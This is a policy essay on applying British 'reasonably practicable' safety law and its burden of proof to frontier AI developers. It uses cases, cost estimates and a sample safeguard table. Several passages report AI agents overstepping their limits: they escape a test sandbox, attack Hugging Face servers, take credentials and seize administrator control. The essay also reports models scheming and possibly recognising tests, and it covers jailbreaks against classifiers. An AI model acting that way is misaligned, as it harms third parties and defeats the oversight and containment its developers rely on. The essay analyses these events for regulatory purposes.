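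Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but couldn't show that it was high either, so they were a weak basis for persuading others to act, and that governments had moved slowly. It had managed its existing safeguards alone at reasonable cost, but thought that some of the stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. RAND had described its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

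Karnofsky added that companies should seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He thinks rules that impose huge costs for modest gains encourage staff to follow only the letter of the rule and make people hostile to safety work generally. The gross-disproportion test also lets a company refuse such measures, but only when their costs grossly exceed their benefits. It would require Anthropic to match a rival's better safeguard even at a considerably higher cost, whereas the new policy commits Anthropic to do so only at a similar or lower cost.

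If Anthropic believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. These requirements are useful, but they don't set a limit on the total risk.

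Many critics thought that Anthropic had broken a promise. In the online discussion of Karnofsky's post, one wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others argued that dropping the promise to pause was quite different from updating a list of safeguards, and that people had made career decisions because of that promise. Another complained that few people had mentioned the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company sold shares. Karnofsky replied that his writing had always presented such commitments as a route to regulation and had discussed escape clauses. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause on its own.

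Critics also said that if competition was forcing Anthropic to weaken its promises, it should say so loudly and call for everyone to pause. Williams and Freund argued more mildly that, by its own reasoning, the company should push harder for regulation. They added that pausing would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas publishing a report would attract much less attention. On balance, they still thought it better to be honest about the limits than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic would probably not have honoured. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

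In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That November it postponed training for six weeks, which shows that a company can sometimes delay while its rivals continue. According to KTVU, Amodei still considered it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, but he wanted to slow down enough to proceed safely. The six-week delay doesn't show that Anthropic could sustain the pause of several years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might eventually require. Still, the competitor argument is much weaker against a delay of weeks than against one of years, so a developer that relies on it should have to say how long the safeguard would take and how far behind its rivals are.

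Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. If the law imposed the same duty on every American developer, none could use its domestic rivals as an excuse for omitting a safeguard. They would still face foreign rivals, but Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, which leaves time for many safeguards that take only weeks.

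## Who has to show that a further safeguard is impracticable?

In Britain, under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a defendant charged with failing to do something "so far as is reasonably practicable" must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The judges in *Edwards* had already put the same burden on the mine owner.

In February 1975, an MP asked the government to move the burden to the prosecution. Harold Walker, an employment minister, refused. He said the section removed any doubt about who carried the burden, and that defendants would already have considered what they could practicably do, because the Act required it (Hansard, 1975). On this view, a defendant only has to produce reasoning it should have done before the accident.

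HSE's *Proving the offence*, part of its enforcement guide, distinguishes evidential burdens from legal ones. A defendant with an evidential burden needs only enough evidence to raise an issue, which the prosecutor must then disprove. Section 40 imposes a legal burden, so the defendant has to persuade the court, but only that its case is more likely true than not. The prosecutor, by contrast, has to make the jury sure of everything it must prove.

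### What the prosecutor still has to prove

In January 2003, Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a construction site when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident. According to *R v Chargot*, an account of the case by the law firm CMS, investigators found various shortcomings but never established the precise cause. Two convicted companies appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, arguing that the prosecutor should have had to prove exactly what they did wrong, but they lost, as SHP's *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008) reports.

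Lord Hope, who gave the leading speech in *Chargot*, explained that sections 2 and 3 of the Act prescribe a result and not a method. The prosecutor must prove that the employer exposed people to a risk, and the employer must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An injury at work will often be enough to prove the risk, but if nobody has been hurt, the prosecutor must identify the danger and show how people were exposed to it. The danger must also be more than trivial or fanciful. Lord Hope gave the example of a headmaster whose conviction the Court of Appeal had set aside because a step on which a pupil fell had not created a real risk.

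The Court of Appeal's *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009) shows how little else the prosecutor has to prove. A nine-year-old boy reached through a gap in a set of electric gates, pressed the button that opened them, and was crushed to death. The trial judge stopped the case against the company that had automated the gates, partly because he thought it could not have foreseen the danger. The appeal judges revived the case, holding that the prosecutor did not have to prove that the risk was foreseeable or that the company had caused the death. Foreseeability might still matter when the company tried to prove its defence.

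If Parliament applied these rules to AI, a prosecutor would not have to explain why a model had behaved dangerously, which even its developer might not know. But if no harm had yet occurred, the prosecutor would have to identify a real danger to particular people or to the public, and make a jury sure of it.

### Is it fair to the defendant?

Mr Davies ran a plant-hire firm. A reversing digger crushed one of his subcontractors to death, and the judge told the jury that Davies had to prove he could not reasonably have done more. After his conviction, Davies argued that this burden violated the presumption of innocence under the European Convention on Human Rights. Lower courts had disagreed about this, and CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* describes a ruling that the accused only had to produce enough evidence to raise the issue.

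In December 2002, the Court of Appeal upheld the legal burden. It admitted that a jury might therefore convict a defendant while still unsure whether the defendant could have done more, but thought this justified. Its reasons, as the Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) summarises them, begin with the point that people who choose to run a business in a regulated field accept the controls that come with it. The prosecutor must still prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached the safety standard, which the judges called "not a formality" (quoted in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*). The defendant knows what it did and why, and in the most complicated cases may have the only relevant expertise. If it only had to raise the issue, the trial would become an argument about what the authorities thought it should have done. The court's final reason was that Davies could not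 be sent to prison.

That last reason disappeared in 2008, when Parliament introduced prison sentences of up to two years. The Lords still approved *Davies* in *Chargot*. In a passage quoted by the legal blog post *Don't mention rights* (2008), Lord Hope compared employers to traders, who can reasonably be expected to check where their goods come from, and contrasted them with people caught carrying drugs, who may not know what is in the package.

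The nursing-home company in *AH Ltd* challenged the defendant's burden of proof again after a resident died from scalding bathwater. Its lawyer argued that HSE now has ample powers to investigate, that both sides call experts in almost every case, and that a director might go to prison even though the jury was unsure of his guilt. The Court of Appeal replied that the Lords had settled the matter. That left the practical question unanswered, and the company's point about investigators' powers is fair for ordinary workplaces.

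The case against putting this burden on the developer is weaker for frontier AI, where the developer employs most of the people who understand the model. A developer knows which safeguards it considered, what they cost and how they performed in tests. The court's reasoning fits less well where the developer also lacks the information. For example, a developer doesn't know how many of its users are planning an attack and can't find out from its own files.

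### The European Commission's challenge

The European directive on safety at work requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and doesn't limit this duty to what is reasonably practicable. According to HSE, the European Commission took Britain to court in March 2005 for adding that limit. The Commission asked for a declaration that Britain had failed to fulfil its obligations (European Court of Justice, 2007).

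The court dismissed the case in June 2007. According to the summary in *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, it held that the directive states a general duty without specifying any form of liability, and so does not make employers liable when they are not at fault. It also held that the Commission, which carried the burden of proof, had not shown how the British clause fell short of the directive.

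The judgment therefore left the British formula in place but gave it little support. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, complained of the judgment's "Delphic obscurity". Paolo Mengozzi, the court's Advocate General, had also advised dismissing the case, but McDonald warned employers that Mengozzi's narrower view of the defence would leave them little to rely on beyond technical obstacles. The EU's later rule for high-risk AI, which requires reducing risk "as far as technically feasible", is closer to Mengozzi's position than to Asquith's.

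### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive?

Suppose a jury thinks it 70% likely that a developer could reasonably have adopted a further safeguard. If the prosecutor had to prove this, the jury would have to acquit, because it isn't sure. Under section 40 the jury would convict, because the developer has to prove that it could not reasonably have adopted the safeguard, and the jury thinks that only 30% likely.

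An AI regulator would more often impose civil penalties or refuse permission, and in those cases either side would usually have to show only that its case was more likely than not. The burden of proof would then decide the outcome only when the evidence was evenly balanced or missing, as it often is for frontier AI. When Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, it said that it could not establish from its tests whether the biological risk was low or high.

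Under the British division of the burden of proof, a gap like that could hurt either side. The regulator loses if it can't show that the risk is more than fanciful. If it does show that, the developer loses unless it can show that the cost of a safeguard is grossly disproportionate, which is hard without some estimate of the risk. The laboratory trial in which novices did about equally well with and without AI help would not be enough to prove either side's case. A law could make the first stage easier by requiring the regulator to prove only that a model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, leaving the developer to prove the rest.

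The burden of proof also adds to the caution already built into pessimistic estimates and the disproportion factor. Suppose the best estimate of a safeguard's benefit is $1 million. A cautious developer triples it to allow for error, and a disproportion factor of 10 raises the most it must spend to $30 million. If the developer must also persuade a sceptical regulator, it may spend even more to avoid the argument, as Fingleton found nuclear operators do. An AI regulator would do better to ask for central estimates with realistic ranges, and let the disproportion factor and the burden of proof supply the caution.

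### Before training, or only after harm?

British employers owe the duty all the time, but section 40 requires them to prove they met it only if they are prosecuted. Offshore operators have to make their case before HSE lets them run a platform. A trial would come too late for an accident that might kill 100,000 people, so an AI law would need something like the offshore rule. It is less clear when developers should have to provide the proof.

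Before training, the developer has no model to test and can only forecast from smaller ones. But some safeguards are cheap only at this stage. Suppose that leaving certain virology papers out of the training data would cost $5 million and bring a safety benefit worth $10 million. Once the model exists, the same safeguard might mean repeating a $1 billion training run. At a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must spend up to $100 million for that benefit, so it must leave the papers out if the question comes up before training but may refuse if it comes up at release. A law that required proof only at release would reward developers for not considering the papers earlier. A regulator could remove that reward by using the safeguard's cost at the time the developer could first have adopted it.

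Internal use needs its own check because thieves can steal a finished model before any customer sees it. The model may also act harmfully on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. The evidence is best just before release, when testers have had weeks with the model. But by then the company has spent the money and may have promised customers a release date.

The developer should keep one document, starting it before training and updating it before internal use, before release, and whenever the model gains new tools or a safeguard fails. The first version could be a few pages of forecasts and design choices.

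Lawmakers must also decide whether a developer can release a model before the regulator has finished reviewing the document. Requiring permission means that a slow regulator delays safe models, but if the developer only has to file the document, a dangerous model may be released before the regulator has read it. Permission, with a deadline for the regulator's answer, seems right for models that have crossed the most serious capability thresholds. Filing should be enough for the rest.

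### What an adequate demonstration would contain

The developer would first list the safeguards it had considered. The list should include any that rivals have published or that its own staff or outside testers have proposed, since the developer could otherwise avoid a safeguard by leaving it out. For each safeguard, it would estimate the risk removed and itemise the cost. If it rejected one, it would give the reason, show how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the decision, and name the events that would make it reconsider.

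The sample below uses the biology model from the earlier comparison of AI laws. The developer has installed the screening system but rejected a proposal to have human specialists check every answer as well. All the figures are invented, and the risk is again assumed to be in the middle band.

| Heading | Developer's entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | A biologist checks every answer about biology before the user sees it |
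| Starting point | With screening, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an attack that kills 100,000 people |
| Risk removed | In a trial, biologists caught 90% of the dangerous answers that screening had missed. The chance falls to 1 in 1 million, which averts 0.9 expected deaths a year, worth $9 million |
| Yearly cost | $3 billion for 1 billion checks, each taking three minutes at $60 an hour; $600 million in profit from customers who leave because answers are slow |
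| Cheaper version | Check only answers to new, unverified accounts. Costs $36 million and averts 0.5 expected deaths, worth $5 million. **Adopted** |
| Reason for rejecting the full version | It costs 400 times its benefit, and the disproportion factor is 10 |
| Uncertainty | If an attack were ten times as likely, the ceiling would rise from $90 million to $900 million, still a quarter of the cost |
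| Review | Every six months, and at once if anyone gets past screening, the model gains new tools, or the cost of a check falls by half |

An outsider can dispute each line of this. The weakest is probably the 90%, because an attacker who fails can ask again, so catching 90% of dangerous answers is not the same as stopping 90% of attacks. If the biologists would stop fewer attacks than the developer assumes, the case for rejecting the full version gets stronger. But the same doubt applies to the cheaper version, since an attacker could open an account and wait until it is no longer new. A regulator would want to see that tested. It might also ask whether the developer had ever seriously considered the full version, which would need roughly 30,000 full-time biologists, or had listed it only to have something to reject.

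### What developers write now

Existing documents cover some of these headings. Developers publish system cards, which are reports issued with a new model that outline its risks and how the company has reduced them. OpenAI's estimate of the extra computing its monitoring uses, for example, is the kind of figure a developer needs to show that a further safeguard is impracticable. Anthropic's risk reports must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe the benefits of going ahead. Readers can learn a good deal from these documents about the safeguards a company adopted, but seldom which ones it rejected and how burdensome those would have been.

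OpenAI includes safety cases, which it still treats as an aspiration, in its plans for making training safer. This means arguing for safety at the right stage, before the model exists. But nobody outside the company can stop a training run that has a poor safety case. If the developer had the burden of proof, such a run would not go ahead.

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued that AI researchers, who have been sketching safety cases since 2024, borrow the name from engineering but leave out much of the method. The researchers tend to write the case once the model is finished, and to argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test what happens when birds hit a propeller, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues also found a sketch that used test results as direct support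 for the claim that a model posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. The 90% in the specimen also lacks an argument connecting it to the claim it is meant to support.

They recommend a case that runs from development until the developer retires the model, backed by a hazard log. In their example, a model has learned about biological and chemical weapons from its training data, and the developer can't remove all of that knowledge. The developer therefore trains the model with human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because that works imperfectly, the developer adds "deliberative alignment", which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it.

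This would supply most of what is needed to show that a further safeguard is impracticable. But the example doesn't include the cost of the next safeguard, and the risk owner would normally be the developer itself, whereas under section 40 a court makes the final decision. The critique is also an argument about method. Feakins and colleagues don't offer data showing that cases written throughout development prevent more accidents, and Leveson had found little evidence of that kind for safety cases in any industry. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the AI researchers they criticise have begun to discuss development.

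Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic complaint. He thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is for collecting evidence about risk, and that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", the rubber-stamp version. Both could be right, because a company that needs a favourable document to release its model has a strong reason to write the rubber-stamp version.

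### Checking the developer's figures

The *Davies* court treated the defendant's knowledge as a reason to put the burden on the defendant. The main difficulty with putting the burden on developers is that a party that holds nearly all the evidence can choose which parts to show.

A regulator could not solve this by designing the safeguards itself. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. Even so, they think regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. They recommend starting with broad principles, having regulators and third parties oversee developers closely, and urgently building up regulators' capacity. Putting the burden of proof on the developer suits that advice,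 because the regulator then only has to find flaws in the developer's argument.

Independent evaluators working inside the company would find more of the safeguards that the developer rejected or left off its list. Amodei's proposal would give them access similar to employees'. They could read internal test results and ask engineers which safeguards management had turned down, and they might hear about a cheaper version that was never listed. But QinetiQ was also independent, and it supported the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it. Evaluators should therefore have to say what they examined, and someone other than the developer should appoint them or, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, license them. There may not be enough evaluators at first. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others says that even California, whose law requires much less, will have to build up its capacity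 for evaluation and assessment.

An evaluator could also write a "risk case", the best argument that the model is unsafe, for the regulator to read alongside the developer's document, as one influential AI paper suggested. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But the ministry was considering them as a replacement for safety cases, so its decision has little bearing on using both. A second document seems worth the extra work when one party controls the evidence.

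Access doesn't help much if the model behaves differently when tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported that a training method called deliberative alignment had reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means that a model secretly pursues its own aims. If the model had partly learned to recognise tests, it would scheme more often in ordinary use, and neither the developer nor an evaluator might be able to tell. Placing the burden of proof on the developer at least makes it responsible for this uncertainty. A developer that can't show how its model behaves unobserved would have to rely on safeguards that work whatever the model intends, such as limits on what it can access.

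British courts don't expect a defendant to prove that no further safeguard was practicable anywhere, so a developer under the same rule wouldn't have to either. The defendant has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, and under *Davies* it can choose how. HSE also advises its prosecutors to present evidence of particular measures that the defendant could have taken, although section 40 doesn't oblige them to. In practice, the parties argue about a short list of real options.

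A more serious worry is that publishing a full demonstration would reveal trade secrets and help attackers. If the developer in the specimen disclosed that its biologists check only new accounts, attackers would use old ones. The regulator and the evaluators could instead see everything in confidence. The public would get a summary giving the safeguards considered, the rough ratio of cost to benefit and the evaluators' opinion, but would have to trust the evaluators about the rest.

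The companies this burden mainly targets can most easily afford it. Showing that 40 safeguards are impracticable, at $50,000 each, would cost $2 million, or 0.2% of a $1 billion training run. Smaller firms could get help from approved codes of practice. Under the 1974 Act, a court treats failure to follow a relevant code as proof of a breach unless the defendant shows that it met the requirement in another way, so a small employer knows where to start. British law does not otherwise lighten the burden for small firms. EGS had a single director, and he would have faced the same burden as a multinational. AI lawmakers have good reason to treat small firms the same way, because a tiny company that strips the safeguards from a published model can create as much danger as the company that trained it. The duty should therefore depend on what the model can do, rather than on the developer's revenue,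 as it does in the FRONTIER Act.

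## What would the test require of the safeguards now in use?

A regulator that applied the gross-disproportion test to AI today would lack much of the data it needs. Developers sometimes publish how much computing a safeguard uses and how often testers get past it, but rarely how many attacks or accidents it prevents. The regulator can still start from the safeguard's cost and calculate how much risk it would have to remove for the test to require it. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million and the disproportion factor is 10, a developer must spend up to $100 million for each expected death averted.

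The table gives the likely verdicts on those values, assuming that the risk is in the middle band.

| Safeguard | Evidence on cost | Evidence on effect | Common practice? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against biological misuse | About 1% more computing, according to Anthropic | Much harder to get past than in 2025; effect on real misuse unknown | At leading developers, but strength varies widely | Required |
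| Protecting model weights | Depends on the standard of security | Chance of theft unknown | Some protection is; a high standard isn't | Basic measures required; the highest standard isn't yet possible |
| Containing agents during tests | About 20% more computing for monitoring, according to OpenAI | OpenAI says it would have caught the July breach a day early | Only since mid-2026 | Required now, and in part before July |
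| Delaying training or release | Interest, or a share of the company's lead | Depends on how the developer uses the time | Mostly after incidents | Required for weeks if there is something specific to fix |
| Withholding weights from download | Falls largely on outsiders | Keeps the release reversible | Developers are divided | Required for the first model with a dangerous ability |

### Filters against biological misuse

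Anthropic has published unusually full figures for its filters. The first version, from 2025, used separate AI models to check users' requests and the answers given by its model Claude. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. But they increased computing by about 23% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, which made them hard to deploy.

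A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a design in which a simple probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger filter. The extra computing fell to about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a single method that drew out fully detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons.

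Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing for its customers. The new filters cost it $100 million, so they need to avert only one expected death a year. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, the filters have to lower its yearly probability by 1 in 10,000. The 2025 version, at $2.3 billion, would have had to lower it by about 1 in 435. Wrongly blocked requests add little to the cost. If the filters wrongly blocked 0.05% of a billion conversations a year, that would be 500,000 conversations, which even at $10 each would add $5 million.

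A developer whose model could seriously help somebody make a biological weapon would therefore almost certainly have to install filters. How much misuse the filters prevent is still unknown, because Anthropic's testers measured how hard they are to beat and not how many people are trying to beat them. Somebody who gets past a filter may also get worse help, a benefit that the success rate of attacks doesn't measure. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised questions in two of the ways attackers use against the older filters, Claude's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. A better disguise might reduce the model's ability less.

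Everyone who wrote that paper worked at Anthropic, so outside tests matter. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the time its testers needed to develop a universal jailbreak, one that works on most dangerous questions, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI still got past every system it tested, and the strength of the protections varied widely, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In February 2026 it introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Anthropic's 1,700 hours of attacks by people are weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who can automate the search. A regulator could reasonably require filters from every developer of such a model without assuming that any particular filter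 is strong enough.

### Protecting the weights

Filters on a company's servers don't protect anyone from thieves who run stolen weights on their own computers. Suppose a theft would create a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, or 1,000 expected deaths. A developer would have to spend $200 million a year on security if that lowered the yearly chance of theft by just 1 in 500.

Only the developer could supply real figures for this calculation, and even it would have to guess the chance of theft. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay by outsiders on the security of models that companies use internally, argues that the protection of these models has fallen behind what they can do. It also warns that a model could become an "insider threat" by copying its own weights out of the company.

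Some improvements are clearly practicable, because a developer has already made them in a hurry. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI moved the family of models involved into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations, and began changing the encryption keys. It locked down most of the models' weights within three days of discovering its part in the attack. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it could not afford the same precautions for its other dangerous models.

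At the other extreme, the test can't require RAND's highest standard of security, which is not yet possible. Most of the argument would be about the standards in between.

The benefit of guarding any one model also shrinks with time. The AI Security Institute found that two leading models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A thief who steals a model today may therefore gain an advantage of only about half a year, at least in cybersecurity. That shortens the period in which a developer can count the benefit, but most of the spending on locks, staff and secure computers also protects the next model.

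### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI switched off some safeguards while testing two models' ability to exploit software flaws, so that it could see what they could do at full strength. It relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them. Agents escaped from that environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they searched Hugging Face's systems for solutions to the test.

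According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They stored what they collected in an account at another company. The security company Rapid7 reports that Hugging Face said its models and datasets had not been tampered with. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

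Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and HSE mainly counts benefits to people's health and safety, so the stolen code would count for little under the test. On HSE's approach, the reason to contain the agents is that their next target might be a hospital. Suppose monitoring the agents during tests costs $20 million a year and stops one escape a year that would have had a 1 in 100 chance of killing 20 people. The monitoring averts 0.2 expected deaths a year, which is just enough to justify the cost. An AI law meant to prevent the kind of damage Hugging Face suffered would have to give that damage a value too.

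OpenAI has since changed its safeguards a great deal. High-risk code must now run on virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. Monitors read the models' written reasoning during training and tests, and page staff at any hour about the most serious alerts. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In November, OpenAI said that the responsible approach for now was to train frontier models with no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

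### Were those measures practicable before July?

The answer depends on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, at the time. Its own account describes several warnings. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down and made repairs. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

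Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company says in its defence that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat, and that some of its research needed outside software packages or web pages. This defence is fair for the spring, because complete isolation would have stopped useful work and the agents' early attempts to get out had mostly looked like odd ways of solving a task.

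It is a much weaker defence for the days after 5 July, because by then OpenAI knew that agents in these tests could take over part of its network. Keeping the tests off for another week or two while staff investigated would have been a very small burden and would probably have prevented the breach.

Monitoring was practicable even earlier. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of agents that its staff used for coding, so it mainly had to extend an existing system to its research. Its estimate of about 20% more computing gives a rough idea of the burden. The danger was also known. AISI had released tools for testing agents safely in August 2025, and in March 2026 it published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their containers. The following month it reported that an agent inside one of its isolated environments had worked out which organisation was running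 the test, despite countermeasures.

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, so catching it in a replay is an easy test. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and on 27 June somebody received an alert and let the test continue. The new rule that staff must pause when in doubt may therefore matter more than the new monitors.

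Two cheaper measures also look promising. The first is removing impossible tasks from the test, which would have taken away much of the agents' reason to look for answers elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from that group, though a task that no model has yet solved may just be hard. The second is using the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its coding agents in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, these made the agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. Instructions like these cost almost nothing, but they can't replace containment. In simulations that AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

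OpenAI was not unusually careless by the industry's standards, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. Even the AI Security Institute had an incident, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents took action against real people. The institute tightened control over internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and redesigned the tests. By 1 October it had resumed most of the paused tests.

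So before July there was no established good practice for OpenAI to follow, and it would have had to do the comparison itself. Developers now have something close to established good practice, because on 16 October three US agencies published ten practices for training and testing AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists strict limits on network access, ways to shut agents down quickly, and a risk assessment before each training run or test. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the practices are voluntary, but a developer that ignored them and had another breakout would find it hard to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

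### Delay, and what it proves that a company was willing to wait

There seems to be no public estimate of what OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 cost or how much risk it removed. The same is true of Anthropic's decision, announced that November, to delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

A delay doesn't reduce risk by itself. The biology model from the comparison of AI laws causes 10 expected deaths a year without screening. If its developer releases it six weeks late, unchanged, and sells it for just as long, the same expected deaths happen six weeks later. If the developer uses the time to halve the risk, it averts five expected deaths in the first year and would have to accept a cost of up to $500 million. The interest lost by postponing $10 billion of income is about $58 million, well below that limit. But if the delay also lost the developer a quarter of a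 lead worth $4 billion, that loss would be $1 billion, and the developer could refuse. The result therefore depends on whether the regulator counts the lost lead and on how rivals behave.

With so little information, a regulator would naturally look at what companies have done voluntarily. A company that chooses to pay for a safeguard evidently thinks it is worth the cost, so it would struggle to claim later that the same cost was grossly disproportionate to the same risk. Its rivals would struggle too, because HSE doesn't accept a firm's smaller budget as an excuse. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

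That inference can be wrong for several reasons. One is that the company may have had other motives for the delay. OpenAI paused after an embarrassing breach, and Anthropic announced its delay in the same month that it sold shares to the public, when a reputation for caution may have been worth money. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but notes that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances force its decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see. If a company gains at least as much from a delay as it loses, the delay is practicable, but it doesn't show how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

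A delay harms some companies more than others, and the harm isn't proportional to the delay's length. Six weeks may take a quarter of the leading company's lead and make no difference to the company in fifth place. A company that can bear six weeks may not survive a year. A company's refusal to wait is no evidence that waiting is impracticable, since the purpose of the test is to make companies do more than they would choose to.

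Relying on the inference too much is also dangerous, because if every voluntary pause became a legal minimum, companies would soon stop pausing voluntarily, or keep their pauses quiet. British nuclear inspectors created a similar problem when they expected each reactor to match the safest features of the last. A regulator would do better to find out what the company fixed during the delay and require other developers to fix the same thing by whatever means they prefer.

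Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing, or "pacing", AI development outweigh the downsides, particularly if governments regulate badly. If pacing becomes necessary, they would have companies move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. A measure aimed at one kind of research, as OpenAI's August pause was, is less burdensome than a general halt, so it could pass the test where a general halt would fail.

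Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told developers in October that they should not release a system if they "cannot adequately control the risks", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). He made no exception for cost, so this is the rule for the intolerable band. In the middle band, a developer would still be entitled to ask what a delay would achieve.

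### When a release can't be undone

A developer that sells access to a model can change its filters, close accounts or withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it can do none of these things once it has published the weights. The duty to keep reviewing a risk and adopt new safeguards as they become practicable cannot apply to a model already on thousands of other people's computers. The developer therefore has to include every year of future use in its assessment before it publishes.

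Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability its testers have missed, and that this ability would cause 10 expected deaths a year. If the developer sells access, notices the problem after three months and withdraws the model, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 × 0.25 = 0.25 deaths. If it publishes the weights and people misuse them for five years, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 × 5 = 5 deaths. Withholding the weights therefore averts 4.75 expected deaths. At $100 million per death averted, the developer would have to give up as much as $475 million to withhold them.

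A developer that delays publication wouldn't have to give up the benefits for good, because it can still publish in six months if nothing bad has come to light. Once it publishes, it can't reverse the decision. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open its option value. The right comparison is therefore between publishing now and publishing later, and a developer gives up considerably less by waiting than by never publishing.

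The strongest reply is that somebody else will publish an equally capable model soon. If that happens in six months, the extra misuse lasts six months instead of five years. The loss from publishing falls to 0.5 deaths, withholding averts only 0.25, and the ceiling drops to $25 million. The gap AISI measured makes six months plausible for cybersecurity. But every developer could use this argument to justify going first, so the baseline for marginal risk matters a lot.

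Safeguards that still worked after a model was published would make the decision easier. One candidate is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this in October on protein models and found that it worked and did little damage to other abilities, but that further training by whoever downloads the model might undo it. People do remove safeguards on a large scale. ThreatDown, a security company, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers describe them as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Many of those models are probably too weak to be dangerous, and ThreatDown sells protection against such threats.

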